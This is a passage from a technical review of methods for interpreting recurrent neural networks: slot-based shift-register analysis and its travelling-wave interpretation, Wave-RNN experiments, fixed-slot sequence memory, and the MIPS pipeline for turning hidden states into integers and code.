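The recurrent matrix does not uniquely determine the slots, even when it is a perfect cyclic shift. For example, the rotation C with rows (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous one moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around. Circulant matrices commute with the cyclic shift, so applying C to the slots gives a new basis in which the recurrent matrix is exactly the same.

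For the three-unit network, the new basis vectors are (4, 1, −8)/9, (4, −8, 1)/9 and (7, 4, 4)/9. W_hh maps the third to the second, the second to the first and the first to the third, just as it does with the real slots. But in this basis the state (−1, 5, −1)/3 has coordinates 1/3, −5/3 and 1/3, none of which was an input.

The readout distinguishes the two bases. W_r has coordinates (0, 0, 1) in the original basis, so it reads only slot 3, but (−1, 2, 2)/3 in the rotated basis, where it mixes all three slots. Any one row of a circulant matrix determines the whole matrix, so only one basis satisfies both requirements.

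The same argument works for larger slots. With eight slots of eight entries each, a matrix that commutes with the shift has 512 free parameters. In slot coordinates the readout is an 8 × 64 matrix, so it also has 512 entries, and requiring it to read only slot 8 fixes all the free parameters.

The sign-flipping edit shows how easily the recurrent weights alone can mislead. In the standard basis, the edited matrix is

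| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To unit 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| To unit 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The items remain in the slots along ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃, because the inputs still enter through all three units and the readout still combines all three. This is true even though this looks like a network that stores one number in each unit, with each number changing sign as it moves.

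### Slots that are not at right angles

An algorithm that uses the readout can still get a slot's direction wrong if it takes the readout's pseudoinverse as that direction. The two-unit repeat-copy network from the start of the report has W_hh with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 1), readout W_r = (−1, 2), and slots ψ₁ = (2, 1) and ψ₂ = (1, 1). The pseudoinverse of W_r is (−0.2, 0.4), which does not point in the direction of ψ₂. W_r maps many vectors to 1, including ψ₂, and the pseudoinverse is the shortest of them.

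Multiplying (−0.2, 0.4) by W_hh gives (1.4, 0.4), and multiplying by W_hh again returns the original vector. In this basis, W_hh therefore swaps the two coordinates exactly, as the theory predicts. However, the coordinates don't match the stored inputs, since the state (7, 5) holds the inputs 2 and 3 but has coordinates of about 5.94 and 6.56.

The error again shows up in the readout, which has coordinates (−0.6, 1) in the computed basis instead of (0, 1) and so draws on both supposed slots. Step 1 guarantees only that W_r reads slot s with weight 1, not that it ignores the other slots. Calculating W_rΨ is a quick way to check.

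An alternative in the October 2023 listing handles this network. It starts from a weighted average of the input weights and the readout, αW_uh + (1 − α)W_r†, and propagates both. At α = 1 it uses only the input weights. Here they are (1, 1), which is slot 2, and multiplying once by W_hh gives (2, 1), which is slot 1. This works because the input weights in repeat copy can write directly into slot s. For most other rules, the theory doesn't specify the input weights, so they are a less reliable starting point. In 2024, Karuvally and colleagues dropped the input term, though α still appears, unused, at the top of the listing.

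### The two published rules

Step 2 uses the rule from the text of the October 2023 paper, Ψ_k = W_hh^(s−k) W_r*. The algorithm listing in Karuvally and colleagues (2024) instead gives Ψ_k = (W_hhᵀ)^k W_r†. The 2023 paper's listing already used the transposed form for the readout term, so it is inconsistent with that paper's text.

The rules give the same answer on repeat copy in an orthonormal basis, where the transpose of W_hh is its inverse and so moves each vector back by one slot. Going back k slots in a cycle of length s is the same as going forward s − k. In the three-unit network, applying the transpose once to ψ₃ gives ψ₁, and applying it twice gives ψ₂.

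If the slots are not orthonormal, the transposed rule does not recover them. For the two-unit network it gives (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4), and the rewritten matrix has rows (−9, 16) and (−5, 9), which does not look like a swap. But multiplying these vectors by 5 gives (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the rows of the *dual* basis. Their dot products with (7, 5) are 2 and 3, the correct inputs.

In repeat copy, the network outputs the item in slot k after k steps. That output is W_r W_hhᵏ h, so the row W_r W_hhᵏ reads slot k. The transposed rule computes the same row as a column, (W_hhᵀ)ᵏ W_rᵀ, but uses it as the basis vector for slot k. Stacking these rows into a matrix and inverting it would give the correct basis vectors, (2, 1) and (1, 1), without any assumption about angles.

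The published descriptions do not make clear which rule produced the figures, but readers can check the code linked in the 2024 paper. If the transposed rule produced the clean matrices, the slots in the trained networks were probably close to orthogonal.

### A rule that returns one direction twice

For tasks other than repeat copy, the two rules can disagree even when the slots are orthonormal. Take three slots of one number each and the rule f = u(t−2), which repeats the second-latest number. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the true slot directions. The interaction matrix is

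| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To slot 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are 1, −1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 0 belongs to e₁, because nothing reads slot 1.

The 2023 rule starts with Ψ₃ = e₃. Multiplying once gives the correct Ψ₂ = e₂. Multiplying again gives e₁ + e₃, because the contents of slot 2 go to both slot 1 and slot 3. Step 3 then removes the transient e₁ and leaves Ψ₁ = e₃, the same direction as Ψ₃.

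The 2024 rule also starts with Ψ₃ = e₃. Applying the transpose once gives e₂, which the rule assigns to slot 1, and applying it twice gives e₃, which the rule assigns to slot 2. Neither vector has a transient part to remove.

| | Ψ₁ | Ψ₂ | Ψ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slots | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
| 2023 rule | e₃ | e₂ | e₃ |
| 2024 rule | e₂ | e₃ | e₃ |

Both rules return e₃ twice, and the 2024 rule also labels e₂ as the wrong slot. The repetition comes from the task, whose sequence repeats every two steps once the output phase is under way, so slot 1 always contains the same number as slot 3.

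If the duplicate is kept, Ψ has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse divides the contents of e₃ equally between the two copies, so a stored 1 appears as 0.5 in each. With the 2023 rule, the rewritten matrix then has rows (0, 0.5, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0). The middle row makes the network appear to add the contents of slots 1 and 3, but this network never adds anything. Dropping one copy leaves e₂ and e₃ as the basis and gives the correct two-way swap. Karuvally and colleagues expect trained networks to learn this smaller basis, but their listing has no step for finding and dropping duplicates.

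### The 2024 error analysis

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Karuvally and colleagues explain why propagation can fail. The recurrent weights apply f before the slots are full, as in the input phase. Moving a vector out of slot s therefore also sends some of it back into slot s, so the result is no longer a clean copy of the previous slot.

In the block notation of the theory, F_k is the matrix through which f uses slot k. One propagation gives

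W_hh Ψ_s = Ψ_(s−1) + Ψ_s F_s,

so the estimate of slot s − 1 is wrong by Ψ_s F_s. Later propagations bring in F_(s−1), F_(s−2) and so on, down to F₂. All the errors vanish only if f reads nothing but the oldest slot, as it does in repeat copy.

Karuvally and colleagues give the Fibonacci rule as a case where the method fails. There are two slots, and slot 2 receives their sum. Propagation starts correctly from e₂, but the next vector is e₁ + e₂ instead of e₁. A state holding a and b then has coordinates a and b − a. The rewritten matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the addition seems to happen in slot 1 instead of slot 2. The readout has coordinates (1, 1) in this basis, which again shows that the basis is wrong. Applying step 3 to both vectors makes the basis worse. One eigenvalue is about −0.62, so step 3 treats its eigenvector as transient and removes that direction. The two vectors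 are then parallel, and the two stored numbers can no longer be told apart.

They describe the error as negligible for some of their other tasks. In an exact linear solution on bits, every entry of F_k is 0, 1 or −1, so the error in a direction can't be small but nonzero; it is either zero or a whole slot vector. Step 3 can correct for the error on tasks like these. In the f = u(t−2) example, it turned the contaminated vector e₁ + e₃ into a harmless duplicate.

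Looking backwards in time avoids the contamination. Once the inputs have stopped, the item in slot k is the output from s − k steps ago. If W_hh is invertible, that output is W_r W_hh^(−(s−k)) h, so the row W_r W_hh^(−(s−k)) reads slot k. For the Fibonacci network, this gives the correct rows, (1, 0) for slot 1 and (0, 1) for slot 2. When W_hh has an eigenvalue of zero, as in the f = u(t−2) example, it has no inverse, so the calculation must use only the persistent directions. For repeat copy, going back s − k steps is the same as going forward k steps, so the calculation recovers the rows behind the 2024 rule.

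This version also guarantees the storage rows by construction, but the weights determine the whole composition row, so it is better suited to identifying f.

### Sensitivity to small errors

Small errors in the dual basis can hide the structure even when the eigenvalues match the theory, as Karuvally and colleagues note.

Such errors change the decoded contents more when the slots are closer to parallel. Suppose two slots lie along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), about 6 degrees apart, and hold 2 and 3, so the state is (5, 0.3). If the algorithm estimates the second slot as (1, 0.12), an error of about 2% of its length, the decoded contents are 2.5 and 2.5. If the slots instead lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an error of the same size turns the second into (0.02, 1), the decoded contents are 1.94 and 3.

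The usual measure of this risk is the condition number of Ψ, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is roughly the largest factor by which decoding can amplify a small relative error. It is 1 for an orthonormal basis and about 20 for the pair 6 degrees apart.

Propagation tends to make the condition number worse because each multiplication by W_hh enlarges the components with the largest eigenvalues the most. The later vectors therefore lean towards the same few directions, and the angles between them shrink. For example, if some persistent eigenvalues have magnitude 1.1 and others 1, the components in the first group grow by a factor of about 1.9 relative to the second over the seven multiplications from slot 8 to slot 1. With sixteen slots, the factor is about 4.2.

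A change of basis does not affect eigenvalues, so the spectrum of W_hh can closely match that of the theoretical Φ even when Ψ is badly conditioned. Anyone using the method should report the condition number of Ψ and the product W_rΨ along with the rewritten matrix, and should also decode some hidden states whose inputs are known.

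## What trained networks showed, and the travelling-wave reading of 2024

Karuvally and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of many trained networks with the theoretical ones. For fewer networks, they also computed the slots and checked whether the stored inputs became visible. The eigenvalues usually matched very well, but a match is weaker evidence about slots than it seems.

### Eigenvalues in four tasks

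In 2023, Karuvally and colleagues trained tanh Elman networks with 64 or 128 units on four tasks, each with eight input vectors of eight bits. Task 1 was repeat copy. In tasks 2 to 4, the rule took its output bits from several slots and could flip their signs.

Training minimised the squared error of the outputs, starting with only the first ten steps after the input phase. Whenever the error on early steps fell below 0.03, the number of scored steps grew by 20%, up to 100. Some networks also had a penalty on squared weights. At the largest penalty, 0.1, every setting ended at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing on bits.

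For the other settings, the table gives the average error in the eigenvalue angles, presumably in radians, over 20 runs with different random starting weights. Test accuracy is in brackets.

| Task | 64 units, no penalty | 64 units, penalty 0.001 | 128 units, no penalty | 128 units, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (repeat copy) | none (97%) | none (88%) | 0.0005 (100%) | none (93%) |
| 2 | 0.0075 (100%) | none (85%) | 0.0055 (98%) | 0.0031 (98%) |
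| 3 | 0.0026 (100%) | 0.0010 (97%) | 0.0031 (98%) | 0.0005 (100%) |
| 4 | 0.0112 (94%) | 0.0011 (100%) | 0.0022 (100%) | 0.0006 (100%) |

In 2024, Karuvally and colleagues added networks with bias terms and got nearly the same results, with values missing in the same four places. The largest error in either group was 0.0152, less than one degree. The agreement is not due to chance, because 64 eigenvalues spread evenly around the circle would miss the eight angles of repeat copy by about 0.2 on average.

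"None" means that the trained matrix and the theoretical Φ had different ranks. A literal comparison of ranks would exclude nearly every network with 128 units, because a trained 128-by-128 matrix almost always has rank 128 and Φ has rank 64 at most. The comparison must have counted only eigenvalues with magnitudes near or above 1, as the published spectral plots do.

The angle errors therefore describe only settings where the number of persistent directions was already right. Repeat copy, the simplest task for the theory, has an angle error in only one of its four settings. Karuvally and colleagues say that networks with accuracy above 94% consistently converge to the theoretical mechanism, and they acknowledge one exception, repeat copy with 64 units and no penalty. The cutoff helps their claim by narrowly excluding another repeat-copy setting without a match, which had 93% accuracy.

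The acknowledged exception is repeat copy, which needs all 64 dimensions and leaves none spare. The networks trained on it learned a solution with fewer persistent directions and still reached 97% accuracy. If that figure is the share of correct bits, and errors are spread evenly and independently, the networks would reproduce only about one in seven eight-vector lists without a mistake.

A small penalty improved the match on tasks 3 and 4. The theoretical matrices for these tasks need fewer than 64 directions, so the penalty may have removed leftover activity without harming the memory. In repeat copy, the penalty probably reduced necessary eigenvalues to below 1.

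### Where the slots became readable

The change of basis worked well on repeat copy with eight vectors of eight bits. Each input moved from slot 8 down to slot 1 and then returned to slot 8. Karuvally and colleagues also show the rewritten weights for one network per task, and these have the predicted layout.

The theory described task 3 less well during the first three steps, because short-lived activity obscured the slot contents. By step 16 the contents agreed with the theory, and each new result appeared in slot 8. The early mismatch is consistent with the linear model's limitation, since it cannot explain how a network fills its slots when its rule uses recent items.

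Two networks trained on repeat copy with 16 vectors of five bits both received the digits 3141 as a pattern of bits. In one, the digits were visible in the slots and moved along as predicted, but in the other they remained unreadable after the change of basis.

The unreadable network had to store 80 bits. Its persistent eigenvalues formed 16 evenly spaced clusters, as the theory predicts, but most clusters contained four eigenvalues and one contained three, instead of the required five. The network therefore had only 63 persistent directions, and the algorithm returned slots with four dimensions instead of five. These slots also interacted with directions outside the supposed memory.

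Karuvally and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a nonlinear code that compresses 80 bits into 63 dimensions. Such compression is possible because each bit takes only two values. For example, if a and b are each −1 or 1, the single number 2a + b holds both bits, as −3, −1, 1 or 3. Its sign gives a, but no weighted readout of the number gives b, which is 1 when the number is −1 or 3 and −1 when it is −3 or 1.

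They did not decode the missing bits, so the nonlinear code remains a hypothesis. Some of the information could also have been in directions with eigenvalues slightly below the cutoff. Either way, the computed slots were useless for reading the memory, even though the clusters were at the correct angles.

This failure also shows a gap in the statistics. The averages over 20 runs are of eigenvalues, while the evidence for readable slots comes from individual networks. It would be more useful to report the share of runs in which the computed slots recover the inputs, and the share of bits they recover.

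### What the eigenvalue match establishes

If W_hh and Φ differ only by a change of basis, they have the same eigenvalues. Karuvally and colleagues justify their test with this fact, but the test depends on the reverse inference, that similar eigenvalues imply the proposed slots.

Consider a linear repeat-copy network with three slots of one number each. In slot coordinates, its recurrent matrix moves every number one place:

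| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To slot 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another set of coordinates describes the same network as one constant mode and two coordinates that rotate together:

| | From constant mode | From rotating coordinate 1 | From rotating coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To constant mode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To rotating coordinate 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
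| To rotating coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.866 | −0.5 |

Both matrices have eigenvalues at 0° and ±120°. If the slots hold 1, −1 and −1, the constant mode is their average, −1/3, and the other two coordinates describe an arrow that turns by 120° at each step. In this second description, nothing moves from slot to slot. But both descriptions are of the same network and predict the same outputs, so eigenvalues can't be used to choose between them.

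Any linear network that solves repeat copy must have the predicted eigenvalues, regardless of how it arranges the bits. For a linear network, the eigenvalue test would therefore add almost no information beyond the fact that the network repeats its inputs correctly.

In a tanh network, the matching eigenvalues are informative because the network could in principle rely on behaviour far from the fixed point, where the linear approximation fails. The match suggests that training has produced something close to a linear solution, though this is evidence about linearity more than about slots.

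Equal eigenvalues don't even guarantee that two matrices are related by a change of basis. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) keeps two numbers unchanged. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) also has 1 as both of its eigenvalues, but it adds the second number to the first at every step, and no change of basis turns one matrix into the other. Such exceptions require repeated eigenvalues, and the theoretical repeat-copy matrix has many.

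Karuvally and colleagues compare only the eigenvalues' angles because, they argue, tanh stops activity from growing and the angles alone determine the behaviour once the magnitudes are large enough. Their own results suggest that the magnitudes also matter. On repeat copy, they drew the random starting weights from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. Standard results on random matrices imply that the initial eigenvalues reach a magnitude of about 1 for the Gaussian weights and about 0.58 for the uniform ones. After training, both groups of networks had the predicted angles, but the Gaussian networks usually had larger eigenvalues, and larger eigenvalues tended to go with longer correct repetition.

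The magnitude of an eigenvalue matters because a value above 1 can keep a memory from fading, as a single unit shows. If h(t) = tanh(h(t−1)), the eigenvalue at h = 0 is exactly 1, yet activity that starts at 1 falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps because tanh keeps shrinking it. With a weight of 1.1, the activity settles at about 0.5.

They can also change what the unit stores. Like the unit with a weight of 2 in the fixed-point example, this one keeps only the sign of its starting value. A network with many units may behave differently, but experiments on −1s and 1s can't show whether its slots hold arbitrary numbers. Karuvally and colleagues note that storing arbitrary real values is hard to learn by gradient descent, even though a linear network can do it.

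### The missing intervention

Karuvally and colleagues did not change the contents of a slot to see how the output would respond, and the 2024 paper reports no such experiment either. They also did not test the repairs they suggest to the rewritten weights.

Suppose a bit in slot 5 of an eight-slot repeat-copy network is 1. Subtracting twice the corresponding basis vector from the hidden state changes the bit to −1. The theory predicts that the matching output bit will flip five steps later and every eight steps after that, while all other outputs stay the same. Random changes of the same size to the hidden state would provide a control.

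Success would support both the computed directions and the linear approximation. It wouldn't refute the description in rotating modes, since changing one slot is equivalent to changing all the modes by particular amounts. Slots would still describe the experiment more conveniently, because each holds one input.

Karuvally and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies mainly to linear rules on bits and to networks that stay close to a fixed point. It also assumes the hidden state is a sum of slot contents. They observed nonlinear storage when the network had few spare dimensions or a strong weight penalty, so they expect the method to fail in those cases.

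### The shift register as a travelling wave

The 2024 paper keeps the matrix from 2023 and gives it a different interpretation. Karuvally and colleagues treat each slot as a position in space and the contents of the slots as a wave that moves through them. The standard equation for a wave that moves in one direction without changing shape is

∂h/∂t = ν ∂h/∂x

Here h(x, t) is the activity at position x and time t, and ν is the speed. With a speed of 1 and steps of 1 in both space and time, the equation becomes

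h(x, t+1) − h(x, t) = h(x+1, t) − h(x, t)

The term h(x, t) cancels, leaving h(x, t+1) = h(x+1, t). Each position takes the previous value of its neighbour, which is exactly the storage rule of a shift register. (The main text of the paper prints the neighbour's index the wrong way round, but the appendix has it right.)

An input vector with d entries produces d separate waves, which travel side by side from slot s to slot 1 and leave there without reflecting. This motion provides the storage. A boundary condition at slot s handles composition by applying f to everything stored and writing the result into that slot.

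In repeat copy, the boundary rule returns the contents of slot 1 to slot s, which joins the ends into a ring. Any pattern on a ring is a sum of regular waves with different numbers of peaks. As the pattern moves, each wave only rotates in phase, and these waves are the rotating modes described earlier. The same activity can therefore be described as a moving pattern or as a set of rotating modes, depending on the question.

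Karuvally and colleagues prove that this model can represent any process in which the next vector depends on the previous s vectors. They store those vectors in the slots and use f as the boundary rule. The proof shows that a suitable wave model exists, but not whether a recurrent network can learn it.

The waves in the trained networks are "hidden" because neighbouring slots need not involve neighbouring units, and an Elman network has no spatial arrangement of units. The 2024 paper presents the trained networks as evidence for waves, but for linear rules they are equally evidence for slots. The wave interpretation is more useful for connecting the matrix to other models, including those with a nonlinear f.

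### Do waves solve the gradient problem?

During training, an error at a late step must influence how the network handles an early input. The gradient that carries this influence back is multiplied by a derivative at each step in between. In the vanishing-gradient problem, each multiplication shrinks the gradient, so it decays exponentially, like activity along a transient direction.

Karuvally and colleagues argue that waves avoid vanishing gradients. Their bound on the first input's influence in a network without waves contains the factor μˢ, where μ limits how much one step can enlarge a derivative. When the network has waves, its hidden state at step s is a sum of all the inputs, each stored along its own slot directions. The derivative of this sum with respect to the first input is just that input's slot directions, with no factor that shrinks as s grows. The final step to the output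 adds a single factor of μ.

The expression is shorter because the multiplication is already done. The first input entered slot s and reached slot 1 after s − 1 applications of W_hh, which preserved the size of its derivative. Any recurrent matrix that preserves lengths has this benefit, including a rotation with no useful arrangement into slots. So the claim that waves remove the need to send gradients backward in time is too strong.

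In their measurements, the gradient consistently shrank exponentially with distance to the input early in training. It became nearly the same at all distances when the largest eigenvalue passed magnitude 1. This fits the wave account and an explanation based only on persistent directions equally well. The argument also does not explain how training forms the slots, since the gradients are weak until then.

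### Self-attention as a boundary rule

For their nonlinear example, Karuvally and colleagues use self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines earlier items in a sequence. The newest vector, h_s, is compared with each stored vector h_i. A better match gives h_i more weight in the next vector:

next vector = Σ_i a_i W_V h_i, with a_i proportional to exp(h_iᵀ W_K W_Q h_s)

The weights a_i add up to 1, and training sets the matrices W_K, W_Q and W_V. Suppose there are two slots with one number each, and all three matrices equal 1. If the older number is −1 and the newer one is 1, the attention weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the next number is about 0.76. If the two numbers are swapped, the newer one still gets the larger weight, and the result is about −0.76. A linear rule that gave these two results would use fixed weights, while attention computes new weights from the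 contents each time.

This makes one attention head, run repeatedly on its own outputs, a travelling-wave model with a nonlinear boundary. Karuvally and colleagues suggest that transformers train more easily because they get an explicit record of the past, while a recurrent network must learn to keep one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test any transformers.

A transformer usually adds new items to its context and leaves earlier ones in place, so the motion exists only if positions are counted back from the newest item. The formula also ignores the order of the slots, except for which one is newest, whereas most language models add position information to their attention. The equivalence holds for the calculation in this simple case but does not describe a full transformer.

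### Networks built to carry waves

Building the wave into a network lets researchers test whether this structure helps. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (Keller, Welling and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wave-RNN, whose units are arranged in rings. The same small set of recurrent weights applies at every position. At the start of training, these weights move all activity one place along the ring per time step, and each input enters at a single point on a ring.

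For comparison, they used a recurrent network whose weights start as the identity matrix, so activity initially stays in place. Both types use ReLU or similar activation functions rather than tanh. One of their tests, like Orhan and Pitkow's, was to copy ten symbols once after a delay.

The Wave-RNN's errors were more than 100,000 times lower than those of the comparison networks at delays of 0, 30 and 80 steps. The larger comparison network had slightly more units than the Wave-RNN and about 403,000 parameters, while the smaller one had roughly 12,000. Even the larger network had trouble with delays longer than about ten steps, while the Wave-RNN copied correctly after 480 steps.

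The wave structure was partly responsible. At a delay of 30 steps, removing the initial shift from the Wave-RNN raised its squared error from about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7 × 10⁻⁴. Starting the comparison network from a shift matrix lowered its error from 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. That network still did worse than the Wave-RNN, so sharing weights around the ring probably helped too.

Keller and colleagues also found that the Wave-RNN had a large advantage in adding two marked numbers in a long sequence. With 1,000 items, it solved the task in about 2,000 training iterations, while the comparison network did not solve it within 60,000. The comparison network was more accurate at classifying handwritten digits from their pixels in normal order, reaching 98.5% against the Wave-RNN's 97.6%. When the pixels were scrambled, the Wave-RNN was more accurate, at 96.7% against 92.5%.

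These experiments give good evidence that a chain can make memory easier to learn, consistent with Orhan and Pitkow's results for chain-shaped starting weights, but they don't establish that ordinary networks develop a chain. Keller and colleagues looked for waves by plotting activity across units and time and taking a Fourier transform of the plot, in which a constant-speed wave appears as a diagonal band. The Wave-RNN's transform had such a band. The comparison network showed no moving activity, even after they sorted its units by peak time.

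That absence does not conflict with the hidden waves that Karuvally and colleagues describe, because sorting single units can miss a chain that runs between combinations of units. Applying the Fourier test to slot contents would avoid this problem, but the algorithm already builds in the shift from slot to slot.

Some Wave-RNNs started with random recurrent weights and no waves, then learned waves during training. Their weights were still shared around a ring, which makes waves much easier to form than in an Elman network. *Nu-Wave State Space Models* (Keller, 2025) extends the idea to state-space models, whose hidden states follow linear update rules. Keller interprets these models as waves with a fixed speed and reports that adjustable speeds let them match transformers on large memory tasks.

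### Slots that stay in place

Karuvally and colleagues contrast travelling waves with memory models in which each item stays in a fixed register. Keller and colleagues do compare their waves to a register, but one in which new items push older ones along. A simple reason for the movement is that constant input weights write every new vector along the same directions, so the previous vector has to move away or the two will mix. Cueva and colleagues similarly argue that memory systems in general usually need changing codes when several inputs enter through shared connections.

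In a nonlinear network, the current state can affect where the next input goes, so the network could instead send the first item to one fixed slot and the second to another. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found both solutions in standard recurrent networks trained to remember a sequence and recall it in order. Some networks kept each item in a fixed slot, while others stored items in directions that changed over time.

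On sequences of unfamiliar length, networks with fixed slots could still use the slots correctly, but those with changing directions recalled items in the wrong order. A shift register shows how such an error could arise. If it has eight slots, the first item is in slot 1 when recall begins after eight inputs, but in slot 4 after only five. A network that always begins recall from slot 1 would then read three empty slots before reaching the first item.

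Wang and colleagues also identified a simple circuit with separate components in the fixed-slot networks. Their results make it unlikely that sequence memory always leads to moving slots, even in standard networks. But Karuvally and colleagues used a different task, which always had the same number of inputs and required continual repetition. That suits a ring, and nothing in the training favoured a solution that works at other lengths.

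Fixed slots resemble activity recorded in the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in working memory, where different positions in a remembered sequence occupy separate subspaces of neural activity. *A tale of two algorithms* (2025) explains prefrontal sequence memory with "structured slots" and relates them to the hippocampus's cognitive maps, its internal models of how places or events are connected. The slots are patterns of activity that the network can control, and they account for tasks ranging from learning a list to recalling an item from a cue. Recurrent networks also learned activity slots on many sequence-memory tasks.

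Once their inputs stop, the repeat-copy networks move their stored items by one slot per step, regardless of which item a user might want to retrieve. To recall an item in response to a cue, a network needs the cue to affect which item reaches the output. A linear network can't do this by adding the cue to its state, because the addition would leave the movement of the stored items unchanged. The cue has to interact with the memory, for example through a gate or the saturation of tanh units.

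*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) also reports slot-like subspaces in trained networks, with task-dependent transfers between them. However, it presents some of its results as support for a rival "resource" model, in which items share a flexible pool of memory instead of occupying independent slots. If the subspaces overlap, changing one item could disturb another, even though a decoder can read both.

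## Turning hidden states into integers and code, 2024

A person still has to interpret the matrix that the variable-memory algorithm produces. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a small recurrent network on a task, simplifies the coordinates of its hidden state, replaces the states with whole numbers or bits, and writes a Python program.

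### A network without preferred units

The networks have the general form

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

where f and g are small feedforward networks that use ReLU in every layer except the last. For each task, an automatic search looks for the smallest network that gets a whole batch of 65,536 test examples right. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden number, and the largest network had 81. To output the input from k steps ago, the search settled on k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each input the network has to hold. These networks therefore have few spare dimensions, unlike the 128-unit networks trained on repeat copy.

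Since f ends in a linear layer, no nonlinearity acts directly on the hidden state h. As in a linear network, any invertible change of basis therefore leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the weights that write and read h change to match. An Elman network lacks this freedom because it applies tanh to its hidden state. Michaud and colleagues attribute the random look of the trained weights to this freedom, and MIPS uses it to bring every network into a standard form.

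### Whitening, Jordan form, Toeplitz and biases

The steps are easiest to follow when f and g are linear apart from constants:

h(t) = W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b

y(t) = U h(t) + c

MIPS starts by whitening the hidden states. It runs the network on the training data, computes the average C of hhᵀ, and replaces h with C^(−1/2)h. This uses the freedom to stretch and shear the space to give every direction the same average squared activity. Whitening reduces numerical errors in the next step but doesn't make the program any shorter, and the next step then undoes it.

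The Jordan step uses the same freedom to simplify W. If W has a full set of eigenvectors, taking them as coordinates makes W diagonal, so no coordinate affects another. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) explains that matrices without enough eigenvectors can be put in Jordan normal form instead, which consists of blocks with a single eigenvalue λ on the diagonal and 1s just above it. Within a block, W − λI maps each basis vector to the previous one and the first to zero.

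A Jordan block with eigenvalue λ = 0 is a shift register whose oldest item drops off the end. The Jordan step can therefore find a chain of slots, as Schur vectors do, but the slots need not be at right angles. It doesn't help with repeat copy, where items return to the start. For the two-unit network, the Jordan step just returns the eigenbasis, which mixes the two inputs.

Small errors in the weights can also hide a chain. In a chain of five slots, a stray weight of 0.001 from the end back to the start moves the eigenvalues from 0 to a circle of radius 0.25. An exact calculation would then return five separate eigenvectors and miss the chain. Michaud and colleagues therefore group eigenvalues that lie within 0.7 of each other. This tolerance is coarse enough to group values that really differ, such as 1 and 0.5. A wrong grouping makes the program less tidy but not less accurate, because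 any invertible change of coordinates preserves the output.

More than one basis puts W in the same Jordan form. A Jordan block commutes with any upper triangular Toeplitz matrix, which has zeros below the main diagonal and the same number along each diagonal. Using such a matrix as the change of coordinates therefore leaves W unchanged but changes V. MIPS uses the one that gives a column of V a single nonzero entry in that block.

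In a two-slot chain, slot 1 receives the contents of slot 2. If the input weights are V = (3, 2), the state after inputs a and then b is (2a + 3b, 2b). Multiplying by the Toeplitz matrix with rows (0.5, −0.75) and (0, 0.5) turns V into (0, 1) and the state into (a, b). MIPS uses the input weights to choose this basis, while Karuvally and colleagues' algorithm uses the readout to resolve a similar ambiguity among cyclic bases.

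Removing biases uses a different freedom, the choice of where zero lies along some directions. If W maps a direction to zero, activity along it affects the current output but no later state, so any constant that f adds along that direction can be moved into the constant in g. In the two-slot chain, this direction is slot 1. If slot 1 always holds a + 5 and the output subtracts 5, both constants can be removed.

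Finally, MIPS rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. For a nonlinear f, it calculates W as though the ReLUs were absent. The changes of basis are still exact, but they are not guaranteed to simplify anything.

### Finding whole numbers in the hidden states

If the inputs are whole numbers and f is linear, the hidden states lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be slanted, stretched and shifted. The integer autoencoder looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that every state is approximately Ak + b, where k is a list of whole numbers.

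In one dimension, turning hidden states into integers only requires finding the greatest common divisor of the gaps between them. Michaud and colleagues give the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 as an example. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.

In two dimensions, the method applies the same idea to areas. Suppose that, after subtracting one state from the others, the differences include (4, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The parallelogram spanned by (4, 0) and (3, 1) has area 4, and the one spanned by (3, −1) and (3, 1) has area 6. Their greatest common divisor, 2, is the area of one grid cell. Since 6 − 4 = 2, subtracting the corresponding vectors, (3, −1) − (4, 0) = (−1, −1), gives a vector that spans a single cell with (3, 1). Adding twice (−1, −1) to (3, 1) then replaces (3, 1) with the shorter vector (1, −1). In the basis (−1, −1) and (1, −1),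 the state at (3, 1) has the integer coordinates −2 and 1.

Real hidden states are noisy, so the program stops dividing once the remainder falls below a tolerance. It tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the integers and the leftover errors.

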